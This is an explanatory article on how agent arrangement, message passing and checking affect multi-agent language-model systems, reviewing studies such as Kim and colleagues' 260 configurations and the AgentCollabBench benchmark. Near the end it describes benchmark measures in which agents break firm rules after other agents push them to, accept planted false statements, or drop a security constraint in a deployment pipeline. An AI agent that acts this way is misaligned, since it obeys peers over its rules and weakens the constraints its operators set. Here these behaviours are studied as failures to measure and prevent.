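# How agent arrangement and checking affect multi-agent language-model systems

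## What a multi-agent language-model system consists of

A multi-agent language-model system is software in which several language-model agents work on one task and pass messages to each other. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text once. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with its own instructions, a memory of what it has done and often some tools, such as a web search or a program that executes code. Developers have built such systems to write software, research questions on the web, analyse company accounts and set up servers. All the agents can use the same model, so two systems built on that model may differ only in their arrangement: which agent gets which part of the work, which agents receive whose messages, and where, if anywhere, the output is tested. Some researchers now claim that this arrangement can matter as much as the quality of the model,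 or more.

### What an agent is, and why people combine several

Definitions of "agent" vary a good deal. One of the shortest comes from Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, whom the programmer Willison (2025) quotes: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". A fuller one comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a comparison of 260 system configurations. Their agent has four parts: a language model, a set of actions (calls to tools, with parameters), a memory, and a decision function that maps the history so far to the next action. At step t the agent selects an action αₜ on the basis of its history hₜ, the environment returns an observation oₜ, and the program adds the pair to the end of the history:

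hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

The history starts as only the task description. After one step, it might also contain a search for "pandas" and the reply "Found 5 files". The model reads the whole history before it produces the next action. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the program shortens the history when it grows too long.

Willison reports in *Building effective agents* that Anthropic's engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang use "agent" more narrowly, only for systems in which the model directs its own process and choice of tools. They call a system a "workflow" if its developers fixed the pattern of model calls in advance. Research on multi-agent systems covers both, and many of the systems it studies combine them, with agents that each run their own loop but are connected in a fixed pattern.

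People combine agents mostly to do more work on a task than one agent can manage. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 agents under it outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. For one question, the systems had to identify all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent split up the question and the agents under it found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed. Developers also hope that one agent will catch another's mistakes.

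A single agent keeps everything it has learnt in one stream of text, and each new step can draw on all of it. Several agents have to compress what they know into messages, which loses information. Kim and colleagues call this the coordination tax. Anthropic wrote, in a passage of its post reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, that this problem is greatest when all agents need the same context or when the parts of a task depend on each other in many places. Anthropic judged at the time that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could truly run in parallel than research did.

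### The system as a directed graph

Kim and colleagues write a system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents. E is the environment they share, such as a folder of code or a set of web pages. C is the topology, the graph of which agents can send messages to which. Ω is the orchestration policy, the rules for turning the agents' work into one result.

*Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the topology as dots for agents and arrows between them, with an arrow from agent aᵢ to agent aⱼ when the output of aᵢ becomes part of the input of aⱼ. The conversation runs in rounds. In round t, each agent reads its original prompt and the round t − 1 outputs of the agents with arrows into it, then writes a new response. A fact known to one agent can therefore reach another only along a path of arrows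 or through a part of the environment that both of them look at.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A merge point is an agent that must combine messages from two or more others into one output. An orchestrator with several workers is also a merge point, but many merge points don't assign work.

A handful of arrangements recur in the literature:

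- Independent agents each attempt the task alone and send their output to an aggregator, which joins the outputs together.
- In a hub with workers (also "centralized" or "star"), an orchestrator sends out subtasks and the workers report back to it, possibly over several rounds.
- In an all-to-all arrangement ("decentralized", or "debate" when the agents argue over an answer), every agent reads every other agent's messages.
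- A hub with peer links adds some direct connections between the workers.
- In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. Yang and colleagues give MetaGPT, a framework for writing software with agents in different roles, as an example.
- In a tree, one agent feeds several, each of which may feed several more, and no branch rejoins another.
- When branches do rejoin, the graph has a merge point. The technical name is a converging directed acyclic graph, or converging DAG; "acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to where it started.

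The table shows these as sets of arrows. The workers are w₁ to wₙ, the hub is h, and the aggregator is g. Each agent takes k steps whenever it runs, and each step uses one call to the model. The hub works for r rounds, the all-to-all group works for d rounds, and the peers exchange messages for p rounds.

| Arrangement | Arrows | Model calls | Small case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | none | k | 10 (k = 10) |
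| Independent | (wᵢ, g) for every i | nk + 1 | 10 |
| All-to-all | (wᵢ, wⱼ) for every i ≠ j | dnk + 1 | 28 (d = 3) |
| Hub with workers | (h, wᵢ) and (wᵢ, h) for every i | rnk + r | 50 (r = 5) |
| Hub with peer links | as for the hub, plus some (wᵢ, wⱼ) | rnk + r + p | 51 (r = 5, p = 1) |
| Chain | (w₁, w₂), (w₂, w₃), … | nk | 9 |
| Tree | one arrow into every agent except the root | nk | 9 |
| Merging branches | two or more arrows into at least one agent | nk | 9 |

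The formulas in the first five rows come from Kim and colleagues, who state them as orders of growth rather than the plain counts used here. The formulas in the last three rows follow from each agent running once. The small case has three workers with three steps each. It uses the limits that Kim and colleagues set in their experiments: 10 steps for the single agent, three debate rounds and five hub rounds. The figure for peer links is a minimum. If each worker repeats its k steps in every peer round, each round adds nk calls instead of one, and the total is 59.

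Real runs tend to stop before the limit. Across their benchmarks, Kim and colleagues counted an average of 7.2 turns (exchanges of reasoning and response) for the single agent, 11.4 for independent agents, 26.1 for all-to-all, 27.7 for the hub and 44.3 for the hub with peer links. This order matches the formulas. The hub averages well below 50 turns because the orchestrator can end the work before the five-round maximum.

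Call counts leave out waiting time and the amount of text the models have to read, both of which matter in practice. Three independent agents can run in parallel and finish in the time of four calls, including aggregation, whereas a chain of three needs nine calls in a row. An all-to-all group of n agents has n(n − 1) arrows, which is 6 for three agents and 90 for ten, and each arrow carries text that the receiving model has to process. A hub with ten workers has 20 arrows.

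### A deployment pipeline that loses a constraint

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for failures in collaboration between agents, opens with an example in which three agents prepare a program to run on a company's servers. They have to produce a Kubernetes manifest, a file that specifies what the server software should run and how. The most important line in the manifest names the container image, the packaged copy of the program that the servers will load.

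A configuration manager agent passes on a hard requirement to use a particular verified image. A security auditor agent, working from different information, specifies another image. A deployment engineer agent receives both messages and writes a manifest that is complete and valid but doesn't include the verified image. The manifest still passes every test of the outcome.

The same pattern appeared in recorded runs. In one run, which used GPT 4.1 mini, an agent stated that all images had to come from an approved private registry and labelled this rule a "Critical Security Constraint". The agent at the merge point then wrote a full deployment file that included the number of copies to run, the update procedure and the resource limits, but left out the registry rule.

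The developers of this pipeline made three choices, and a different decision on any of them might have saved the image.

They chose who is connected. The graph has two arrows, from the manager to the engineer and from the auditor to the engineer, so the engineer is a merge point and the auditor never sees what the manager wrote. In a chain from manager to auditor to engineer, the auditor would have had the verified image in front of it before naming another one. (It might still have dropped it, of course. A chain gives each agent in the middle a chance to leave something out.)

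They also chose a conversation protocol, which is the set of rules for who speaks when, for how many rounds, and when the conversation ends. Here each agent speaks once. The engineer could have asked the two agents that feed it which image was right if there had been arrows back to them and a second round. A rule that senders must mark hard requirements and receivers must repeat them word for word would change the protocol without adding any arrows.

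Finally, they chose what to check. A checking step tests an output before the system passes it on, using another agent, a vote, a test or ordinary program code. This pipeline tests whether the manifest is valid. A few lines of code comparing the image in the manifest with the image the manager had verified would have stopped the file, regardless of the graph and protocol.

Experiments often change more than one of these at once, which makes their results harder to interpret. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the aggregator for the independent agents deliberately only joins their outputs together, without comparing them. The orchestrator in the hub arrangement cross-checks the workers' reasoning before combining their results. A difference in score between the two therefore reflects both how the agents are connected and how their work is checked, which the label "topology" groups together.

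### The claim in three versions

The claim that arrangement matters comes in different strengths, and evidence for a weak version does little for a strong one.

The weak version holds that rearranging the agents changes the score by more than chance, even when the model stays the same. Yang and colleagues offer modest support for this. They report differences of up to 10% between four structures on questions of general knowledge, school mathematics and short programming tasks, with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Their comparison doesn't include a single agent, so it shows that some groups do better than others but not whether any group does better than one agent alone.

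The middle version is that structure has as large an effect as the choice of model. Mazumder and colleagues assert this for one outcome, whether a marked piece of information survives as it passes through the agents. In their experiments, topology accounts for 7–40% of the variance in survival, depending on the model. They did not test whether survival correlates with task success.

The strong version of the claim is that structure matters more than the model. Mazumder and colleagues come close to it when they write that "scaling model intelligence alone is no substitute for architecture", but that sentence only denies that a better model is enough. To establish the strong version, someone would have to show that a weaker model in a good arrangement beats a stronger model, either alone or in an ordinary arrangement, at the same cost and on more than one kind of task.

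The middle and strong versions share a problem that more data cannot solve, which is that the size of an effect depends on the range of things compared. Structure will look decisive if a study compares four models of similar ability and includes some very bad topologies, while the choice of model will look decisive if the models are three years apart and the four topologies are all sensible. So "as large as" and "more than" are meaningful only for a stated set of models and structures, ideally the ones a developer would realistically choose between.

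### Why a fair test needs matched compute and a single-agent baseline

A group of agents can appear to work better than a single agent simply because it uses more computation. According to Anthropic's post, as excerpted by Slashdot, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. Anthropic found that token use by itself explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The 90.2% gain on its internal evaluation may therefore come more from using more tokens than from dividing the work among agents. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

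Matching compute rules out this explanation. Every arrangement gets the same budget of tokens or steps, so any remaining difference has to come from how the arrangement uses it. The single-agent baseline is the score of one agent that does the whole task alone with the same tools. In the deployment example, that agent would read both the manager's and the auditor's instructions. If it also drops the verified image, the fault lies in how the model handles conflicting instructions, and rearranging the agents addresses the wrong problem. Independent agents are another useful control because they show what several parallel attempts achieve without communication.

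It is hard to give a single agent and a group of agents the same token budget. Kim and colleagues kept prompts and tools identical, allowed the single agent more steps than each agent in a group, and report an equal budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. They also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 13.6 for the hub with peer links, at nearly the same success rate (0.466 and 0.452). These figures are consistent only if the hub with peer links used almost five times as many tokens in total. The comparison is still one of the more careful ones available, but whether the budgets were equal depends on which tokens the experimenters count.

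There is also a case against treating matched compute as the only standard. A user who needs an answer in ten minutes may be willing to pay for five agents working in parallel. A single agent also cannot always use a larger budget, because once its history fills the context window, extra steps push out earlier ones. Getting past that limit is one of the main reasons to add agents. A comparison at equal compute shows whether the arrangement itself helps, but a developer deciding whether to buy the larger system needs each arrangement's score and price at the budget it would actually run on.

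## Dividing a task among agents

When a developer divides a task among agents, they can work on the parts at the same time. But the agents lose some information when they tell each other what they found, and each has a smaller share of the budget. Whether working in parallel is worth these drawbacks depends heavily on how the task is structured.

### How the shape of a task limits the gain

A task graph is a convenient way to describe that shape. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) borrows the idea from distributed computing. Each node is a piece of work, and an arrow from one piece to another means that the second can't start until the first is finished. (Arrows in a topology instead show messages passing between agents.) Three agents can start at once if three separate pieces all lead into a final one, but only one agent can work at a time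 if the pieces form a line.

Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, puts a number on this. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and N agents do it, the whole job can speed up by at most

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Amdahl's law limits how much faster a team can finish a task, based on p, the fraction of the work that can be done in parallel. With p = 0.95, three agents can finish up to 2.7 times faster than one, and the limit for any number of agents is 20 times. With p = 0.5, three agents can finish up to 1.5 times faster, and the limit is 2 times. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested this with subtasks assigned to agents in advance, to isolate the effect of the task's structure, and the speedups stayed within the law's limits. The law covers only speed and leaves out the time agents spend communicating.

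In practice, messages lose information. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), which is mainly theoretical, describes a hierarchy of agents by how faithfully a message of a given length conveys its sender's information and how strongly the agents' errors are correlated. As the hierarchy grows, its performance approaches a fixed point, so adding more agents eventually improves it by almost nothing. Only better messages or agents with less correlated errors can move that fixed point.

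The thinner budget is easiest to see with actual numbers. The 4,800 reasoning tokens that Kim and colleagues report per trial, divided by the turns they counted, come to about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent, 170 for a hub with workers and 110 for a hub with peer links. An agent with 110 tokens can write roughly 80 words before it has to act or pass its work on. (These figures assume that the budgets really were equal, which the reported successes per token put in doubt.)

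### The 260 configurations

The most detailed evidence on dividing tasks comes from the latest version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Kim and colleagues first ran nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks, a total of 180 configurations, and later added 80 more on two programming benchmarks. The arrangements are a single agent, independent agents, a hub with workers, an all-to-all group and a hub with peer links. The models are three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5; Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has published the study as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

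The benchmarks differ a lot in what they demand:

- Finance Agent has 50 questions about companies that would take an expert 15 to 30 minutes each.
- Workbench has 100 office tasks, such as managing calendars and email through a set of software functions.
- BrowseComp-Plus has 100 questions whose answers lie scattered across several web pages.
- PlanCraft has 100 tasks in which the agent makes an item in the game Minecraft.
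- SWE-bench Verified asks for fixes to real faults in published software, and Terminal-Bench for work at a computer's command line. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. The average for the two programming benchmarks covers the nine models that Kim and colleagues list for them, which include Gemini 3 Flash instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

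| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Hub with workers | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Workbench | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| PlanCraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |

Groups clearly outperform the single agent only on the Finance Agent benchmark. PlanCraft is the only benchmark on which every group scores far below the single agent. On the other four, the hub and the all-to-all group score within seven points of the single agent.

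### A financial question and a crafting task

Suppose a user asks a question like those in the Finance Agent benchmark: why did a company's profit margin fall, and did its competitors have the same problem? The orchestrator assigns the company's revenue to one worker, its costs to another and the competitors' margins to a third. No worker needs to know what the others are doing. Each searches company filings, reads a lot of text and sends back a few numbers with a sentence of explanation. If the cost figures are missing a quarter, the orchestrator can request it in the next round. The orchestrator then compares the numbers and writes the answer. The messages lose very little information that matters because the answer depends on the numbers, not on the pages they came from. On Finance Agent, the hub raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

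A task in the style of PlanCraft might give the agent two logs and ask for a wooden pickaxe. The agent turns the logs into eight planks, turns two of the planks into four sticks, and combines three planks with two sticks. A single agent can do this in a few steps, and it sees what is left after each one. If an orchestrator instead gives the planks to one worker, the sticks to another and the final assembly to a third, each worker has to wait for the one before, so nothing runs in parallel. If the second worker turns six planks into sticks, the third has only two planks and the task fails. To avoid this, each worker needs an exact and current list of the inventory, and it then repeats the single agent's reasoning with extra messages in between. Scores on PlanCraft fell by 39% with a hub and peer links, 41% in the all-to-all group, 50% with a plain hub and 70% with independent agents.

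Relative percentages make the gain look bigger than the loss. In points, the hub gained 28 on Finance Agent and lost 29 on PlanCraft.

The loss on PlanCraft is better supported than the gain on Finance Agent. Under the study's limits, a hub's three workers could take up to 45 steps in total, while the single agent could take only 10. Some of the gain on Finance Agent may come from those extra steps. On PlanCraft, the groups did worse despite having the same advantage, so a shortage of total steps can't explain the loss.

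Kim and colleagues report that using a group of agents changed scores by an average of −3.5% across the four original benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.6% to +25.7% and a standard deviation of 45.2%. The minus sign may be a mistake, because the centre of the interval is about +3.6% and the percentages they give for the separate arrangements also average slightly above zero. Either way, the average is close to zero and useless for choosing an arrangement, because it mixes tasks where groups nearly double the score with tasks where they halve it.

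Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to decomposability, meaning how far a task breaks into parts that don't depend on each other. This is plausible for Finance Agent and PlanCraft, but they had no independent measure of it. They scored each benchmark's "complexity" between 0 and 1, and these two scored almost the same, at 0.407 and 0.419. They also suggest that groups help below a complexity of about 0.40 and hurt above it, but Finance Agent, where groups helped most, is above that threshold. The score also partly depends on how much performance dropped when several agents worked on the benchmark, so it can't be used to predict that drop. A stricter test would draw a graph of each task's dependencies before any agent ran, then check whether tasks with more parallel branches gained more.

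### The regression

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, an equation that predicts the success rate of a configuration from its measured properties. Its predictors fall into four groups:

- the model's capability, on an index built from other benchmarks, along with the number of tools and the number of agents
- the single-agent baseline on the same task
- coordination measures, namely overhead (extra turns relative to a single agent), messages per turn, redundancy (how similar the agents' outputs are), efficiency (success divided by relative turns) and error amplification
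- interactions, which are products of two predictors and allow the effect of one to depend on the other

They judged the equation by cross-validated R², the share of the variation in success rates that it predicts in configurations left out of the fitting. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. In the version with 180 configurations, a simple equation using only capability, tools and agent count reached 0.283, and the full equation reached 0.513. This looked like good evidence that measurable properties of coordination determine performance. With all six benchmarks, the simple equation reaches 0.360 and the full one 0.373, so the coordination measures and interactions together now add 0.013.

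One reason may be that the coordination measures contain so little information. Kim and colleagues calculated one value per arrangement and used it on every benchmark, so the hub always has an overhead of 285% and the all-to-all group 263%. The five arrangements give only five combinations of values, too few for any regression to separate the effect of overhead from that of redundancy or message density. Efficiency has another problem, because it includes the success rate that the equation is supposed to predict.

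The 260 configurations are also not 260 independent observations. Every configuration on Workbench shares the same 16 tools, for example, so the number of tools has at most six distinct values in the whole data set. Kim and colleagues therefore recalculated the uncertainties with the configurations clustered by benchmark. Some standard errors grew by up to 2.9 times, and most of the findings lost statistical significance:

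| Predictor | p, ignoring clusters | p, clustered by benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent baseline | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Error amplification × baseline | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Model capability | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Baseline × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| Number of tools | below 0.001 | 0.172 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 |

The claim that coordination hurts performance most on tasks with many tools now belongs in the last row, as a pattern that may or may not hold. In the earlier version, its coefficient was the second largest among the interactions, after baseline × number of agents. Groups never did very badly on Workbench, the benchmark with 16 tools, and the all-to-all group did slightly better on it than the single agent.

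In a January 2026 post for Google, Kim and colleagues wrote that the equation identifies the best strategy for "87% of unseen task configurations". Picking at random would be right 20% of the time, and a rule based only on model capability 54%. But the unseen configurations came from benchmarks already used to fit the equation, with other models or arrangements. The 87% figure therefore doesn't cover new kinds of task. It means that someone who has results for several models on PlanCraft can usually tell which arrangement will suit another model on PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the equation has trouble predicting absolute success rates on a benchmark it was not fitted to.

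The equation also predicted poorly when Kim and colleagues tested it on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models they had not used to fit it: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that the hub with peer links would be best for all three, with a score of 56%. That arrangement actually scored 39%, 44% and 40%, and the plain hub or the all-to-all group did better every time. With GPT-5.2, a single agent also did better, scoring 45%.

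### The 45% threshold

In the study's best-known result, Kim and colleagues found that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They call this capability saturation. An intuitive explanation is that a strong single agent leaves fewer failures for a group to fix, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

The number comes from the regression on the 180 configurations. Two of its terms describe how success changes with the number of agents n, one for agent count alone and one for agent count multiplied by the single-agent baseline P_SA:

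change in success per unit of log(1 + n) = 0.063 − 0.408 × P_SA

Here P_SA is in standard deviations from its average. The right-hand side reaches zero at P_SA = 0.063/0.408 = 0.154, and Kim and colleagues convert this into a raw score of about 45%. (The average baseline was 46.6%, so a value above the average should come out a little higher than that.)

The latest version calls saturation its most robust finding because the single-agent baseline remains significant after clustering (p = 0.004). This supports saturation less than it appears to, because the baseline by itself mostly reflects how easy a task is, and groups tend to do well where one agent does. The product of baseline and agent count tests whether extra agents help less as the baseline rises, and that term weakens to p = 0.105. The product of error amplification and baseline remains significant and offers some indirect support,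 since the arrangements with the most errors in their traces fall furthest behind on tasks where a single agent does well.

The raw scores are better evidence for saturation than the regression is. Every model attempted the same 20 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, so differences in decomposability can't explain why some models gained and others lost. GPT-5 nano scored 5% alone and between 25% and 35% in groups, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70% alone and between 30% and 55% in groups. Kim and colleagues report that the 45% rule matched 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs (94%) across both programming benchmarks.

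Their published scores reproduce this figure, 15 out of 16, if the rule refers to the best of the four groups and Gemini 3 Flash is excluded. But picking the best of four favours the groups, because even if all five arrangements were equally good, the best group would beat the single agent by luck about four times in five, ignoring ties. If the rule uses the average of the four groups instead, it still holds for all seven pairs at or above 45%, but for only six of the nine below it. So there is fairly good evidence that groups lower scores where a single agent is strong, but much weaker evidence that they raise scores where it is weak. Terminal-Bench is consistent with this, since single agents averaged 34% there and a hub lowered the average to 28%.

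Small samples also produce some appearance of saturation, even if none exists. With 20 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Groups will tend to look worse beside a single agent that scored high by chance, and helpful beside one that scored low by chance.

*PACE* (2026) also objects to measuring gains in percentage points, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and gains therefore shrink near the top whatever the agents do. A rise from 90% to 95% is only five points, but it eliminates half of the failures. *PACE* recommends the log odds ratio, which compares the odds of success, p/(1 − p), and doesn't compress near the top. It also sets a different compute standard for each half of the claim. A study showing that groups do worse should give the single agent no more compute than the group, while a study showing that groups do better should give it at least as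 much. By that standard, the losses above 45% are better supported than the gains below it, unless the budgets really were equal.

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page of the same name. OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Frontier models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Such faults affect all five arrangements, so the comparison between them may still hold, but a threshold at a particular score is reliable only if the scores are accurate.

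*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tests the rule on systems that help a customer under a written policy. The customer, played by another model, holds some of the information and, in the telecom tasks, some of the controls. With one fixed simulated customer, the single agent was the better choice at every level of capability, including below 45%, and cost much less. The customer reveals facts turn by turn, so an orchestrator can't know in advance how to split the work. But only two cases were clearly below 45%, and with a different simulated customer, a tie near the threshold became a ten-point gain for the group.

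A developer can still use the threshold as a warning that adding agents may waste money when one agent already does well. But a low score alone doesn't justify adding agents. The Decoder, an AI news site, covered the version with 180 configurations and sensibly advised starting with a single agent and switching to several only if the task splits into independent pieces and the single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time.

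### Two measures of error

The claim that independent agents multiply errors by 17 comes from the same early version. The Google post gave error amplification as 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a hub, and The Decoder wrote that errors compound up to 17 times faster than with a single agent. This cannot mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, and even a system that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures.

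In the earlier version Kim and colleagues defined error amplification as the failure rate of the group divided by that of the single agent. The latest version separates two measures. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from an analysis of the tokens in the traces, the records of what the agents wrote during a run. The ratio of failure rates is about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates that Kim and colleagues publish give somewhat lower ratios:

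| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate | Failure ratio | Trace measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 0.534 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 0.370 | 0.630 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Hub with workers | 0.463 | 0.537 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hub with peer links | 0.452 | 0.548 | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| All-to-all | 0.477 | 0.523 | 0.98 | 7.8 |

For independent agents, calculating the ratio on each of the four original benchmarks and then averaging gives 1.24 instead of 1.18, because PlanCraft raises the average. The success rates in this table appear unchanged in both versions of the study and match the averages of the original four benchmarks, although the latest version presents them as covering all six.

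Independent agents do worst on both measures, which gives the warning about them some support. But the system did not take a majority vote of their answers, and doing so might have improved the results a lot. The comparison between a hub and an all-to-all group is less clear, because the hub looks safer in the traces (4.4 against 7.8) but the all-to-all group fails slightly fewer tasks.

Hubs look better in a third set of figures from the study, which covers factual errors. Kim and colleagues found that arrangements in which agents check each other had 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer on Finance Agent. Independent agents had 4.6% more. A hub can hardly multiply errors by 4.4 and also reduce them by a fifth if "error" means the same thing in both measures. Trace length doesn't explain the difference, since the independent agents had the highest amplification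 but took fewer turns than any other group. The trace measure may be useful for comparing how mistakes spread during a run, but it is of little use for predicting how many tasks will fail.

The breakdown by error type is more informative about what happens to context. An omission here is a failure to use information established earlier. Omission rates were 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for all-to-all groups and 8.3% for hubs. So having an orchestrator combine the agents' work seems to have preserved more context than was lost in messages. Adding peer links to the hub increased another kind of error. Misread messages, conflicting assignments and agents with different understandings of the current state affected 12.4% of the output of the hub with peer links, compared with 1.8% for the plain hub.

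### How many agents, and which models

Kim and colleagues conclude that three or four agents are the limit under a fixed budget. They base this on a curve fitted to the number of turns T in a run with n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

An exponent above 1 means the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. The curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn out of a total of 4,800. However, the curve was fitted to averages from groups of at most four agents. In tests of larger groups, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in the all-to-all arrangement and gained little beyond five agents in the hub arrangement.

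The limit differs in other systems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight. Total token use kept rising as the group grew, so a group of eight does not necessarily use the fewest tokens overall or perform best. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents with a system called ScaleMAS. Its agents publish findings to a shared store and build on the ones that look useful, and no agent assigns work to another. The rival systems in the same tests showed the usual diminishing or negative returns, which the paper attributes to agents having to read an unlimited amount of each other's text. If that is right, the limit of three or four agents is specific to the arrangements Kim and colleagues tested, and a different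 way of sharing information can raise it.

A developer can also save money by giving some of the work to weaker models. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed groups on BrowseComp-Plus. All seven mixed hubs did worse than a hub made up entirely of the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average. Mixed hubs did better with the strong model among the workers than as the orchestrator. GPT-5 nano directing GPT-5 scored 21%, and GPT-5 directing GPT-5 nano scored 19%. The Claude and Gemini pairs showed the same order, with gaps of five points. These gaps are small for 100 tasks, but all three point the same way, which is somewhat reassuring. The study's claim that a Claude hub with a weak orchestrator beat the all-strong version by 31% needs caution. It appears in a figure caption that uses a score of 32% for the all-strong hub. The results table gives that hub 43%, which puts the mixed hub one point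 behind.

Mixed all-to-all groups did about as well as groups of the stronger model, averaging two points higher. In one comparison, an all-to-all group with one GPT-5 agent and two GPT-5 nano agents scored 51%, while a hub in which every agent was GPT-5 scored 34%. Chance alone would not usually produce a gap that large with 100 tasks. The likely cause is how the agents were connected and combined their answers, because all-GPT-5 groups show a similar gap, with 50% in the all-to-all arrangement and 34% in the hub. However, this is one comparison picked from many, on one benchmark and without matched costs, so it doesn't establish that arrangement can outweigh the choice of model.

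## Who receives whose messages

The all-to-all GPT-5 group's 16-point lead over the GPT-5 hub may be partly due to how information moved. The topology determines which agents read a fact or a mistake directly, which get it second-hand or not at all, and how many chances each agent has to pick it up.

### How a fact or an error travels

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one agent in a chain of five knows that a project's budget is $500, and each agent that reads this has a 95% chance of repeating it in its own message. The fact has to make four hops to reach the end of the chain:

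0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

Each agent reads only the previous agent's message, so once one agent leaves out the budget, all the later ones work without it. The last agent's output contains the budget 81% of the time.

Now suppose the fifth agent also receives a message from a sixth, which knows nothing about the budget. That makes the fifth agent a merge point. Let's say it keeps the budget only 80% of the time:

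0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.69

One merge of this kind loses about as much information as four ordinary hops. If both incoming messages contained the budget, the fifth agent would have two chances to notice it, so merging is risky mainly for facts that appear in only one message.

In a tree, the first agent might write to two others, each of which writes to two more. The four agents at the bottom are two hops from the source, so each has a 90% chance of receiving the budget. The chance that all four receive it is 0.95⁶, or 74%, because all six messages must include it. The branches never rejoin, so no agent at the bottom can compare its version with another branch's.

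In an all-to-all network, every agent is one hop from the source. An agent that misses the budget in the first round can read it again in the second, both from the source and from the agents that noticed it. If only the source repeats it, the chance of missing it twice is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, assuming the two misses are independent. The real chance may be higher, because an agent that overlooked a detail once may overlook it again for the same reason.

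Agents pass on errors in the same way. If the budget is really $300, the wrong figure of $500 has an 81% chance of reaching the end of the chain, unless an agent checks it. The repetition in an all-to-all network preserves a wrong figure as well as a right one. An agent that reads $500 in four messages may take this as confirmation, even though the number in all four came from the same source.

The number of rounds also limits how far information can travel. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) models a group as agents that run K rounds over a graph without loops, with K either fixed in advance or decided by a rule for stopping early. If all the agents write at the same time, a fact travels along one arrow of the graph per round. If a rule stops the conversation after three rounds, an agent four arrows away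 never receives the fact, however reliable the agents in between are.

### Tags planted in 900 tasks

Mazumder and colleagues measured how much real agents lose at each hop. Their benchmark, AgentCollabBench, has 900 tasks in software engineering, server operations and data engineering, with 180 for each of five topologies: a chain, a tree, merging branches, an all-to-all network and a "custom" graph, which contains loops and fits none of the other types. Each group has two to six agents, which all use the same small model: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GPT 4.1 mini, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B or Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

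Each task contains something planted, and the four measures describe what happens to it:

- *Tracer durability* follows a tag, such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, that the agents should pass on word for word. The score is the deepest layer of the graph at which the tag appears, divided by the depth of the whole graph.
- *Instruction decay* is the share of an agent's turns in which it breaks a firm rule after other agents have encouraged it to.
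- *Consensus pollution* is the share of responses that treat a planted false statement as true.
- *Cross-task leakage* is the share of private tags from one task that turn up in the group's output on the next task.

A program computes the first and last measures by searching for the tags, so anyone can recompute them exactly. The other two are less certain because another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judges them. Two people who both labelled 120 of these responses agreed on 87.5% of them, and the published figures for agreement between people and models are for two other judge models.

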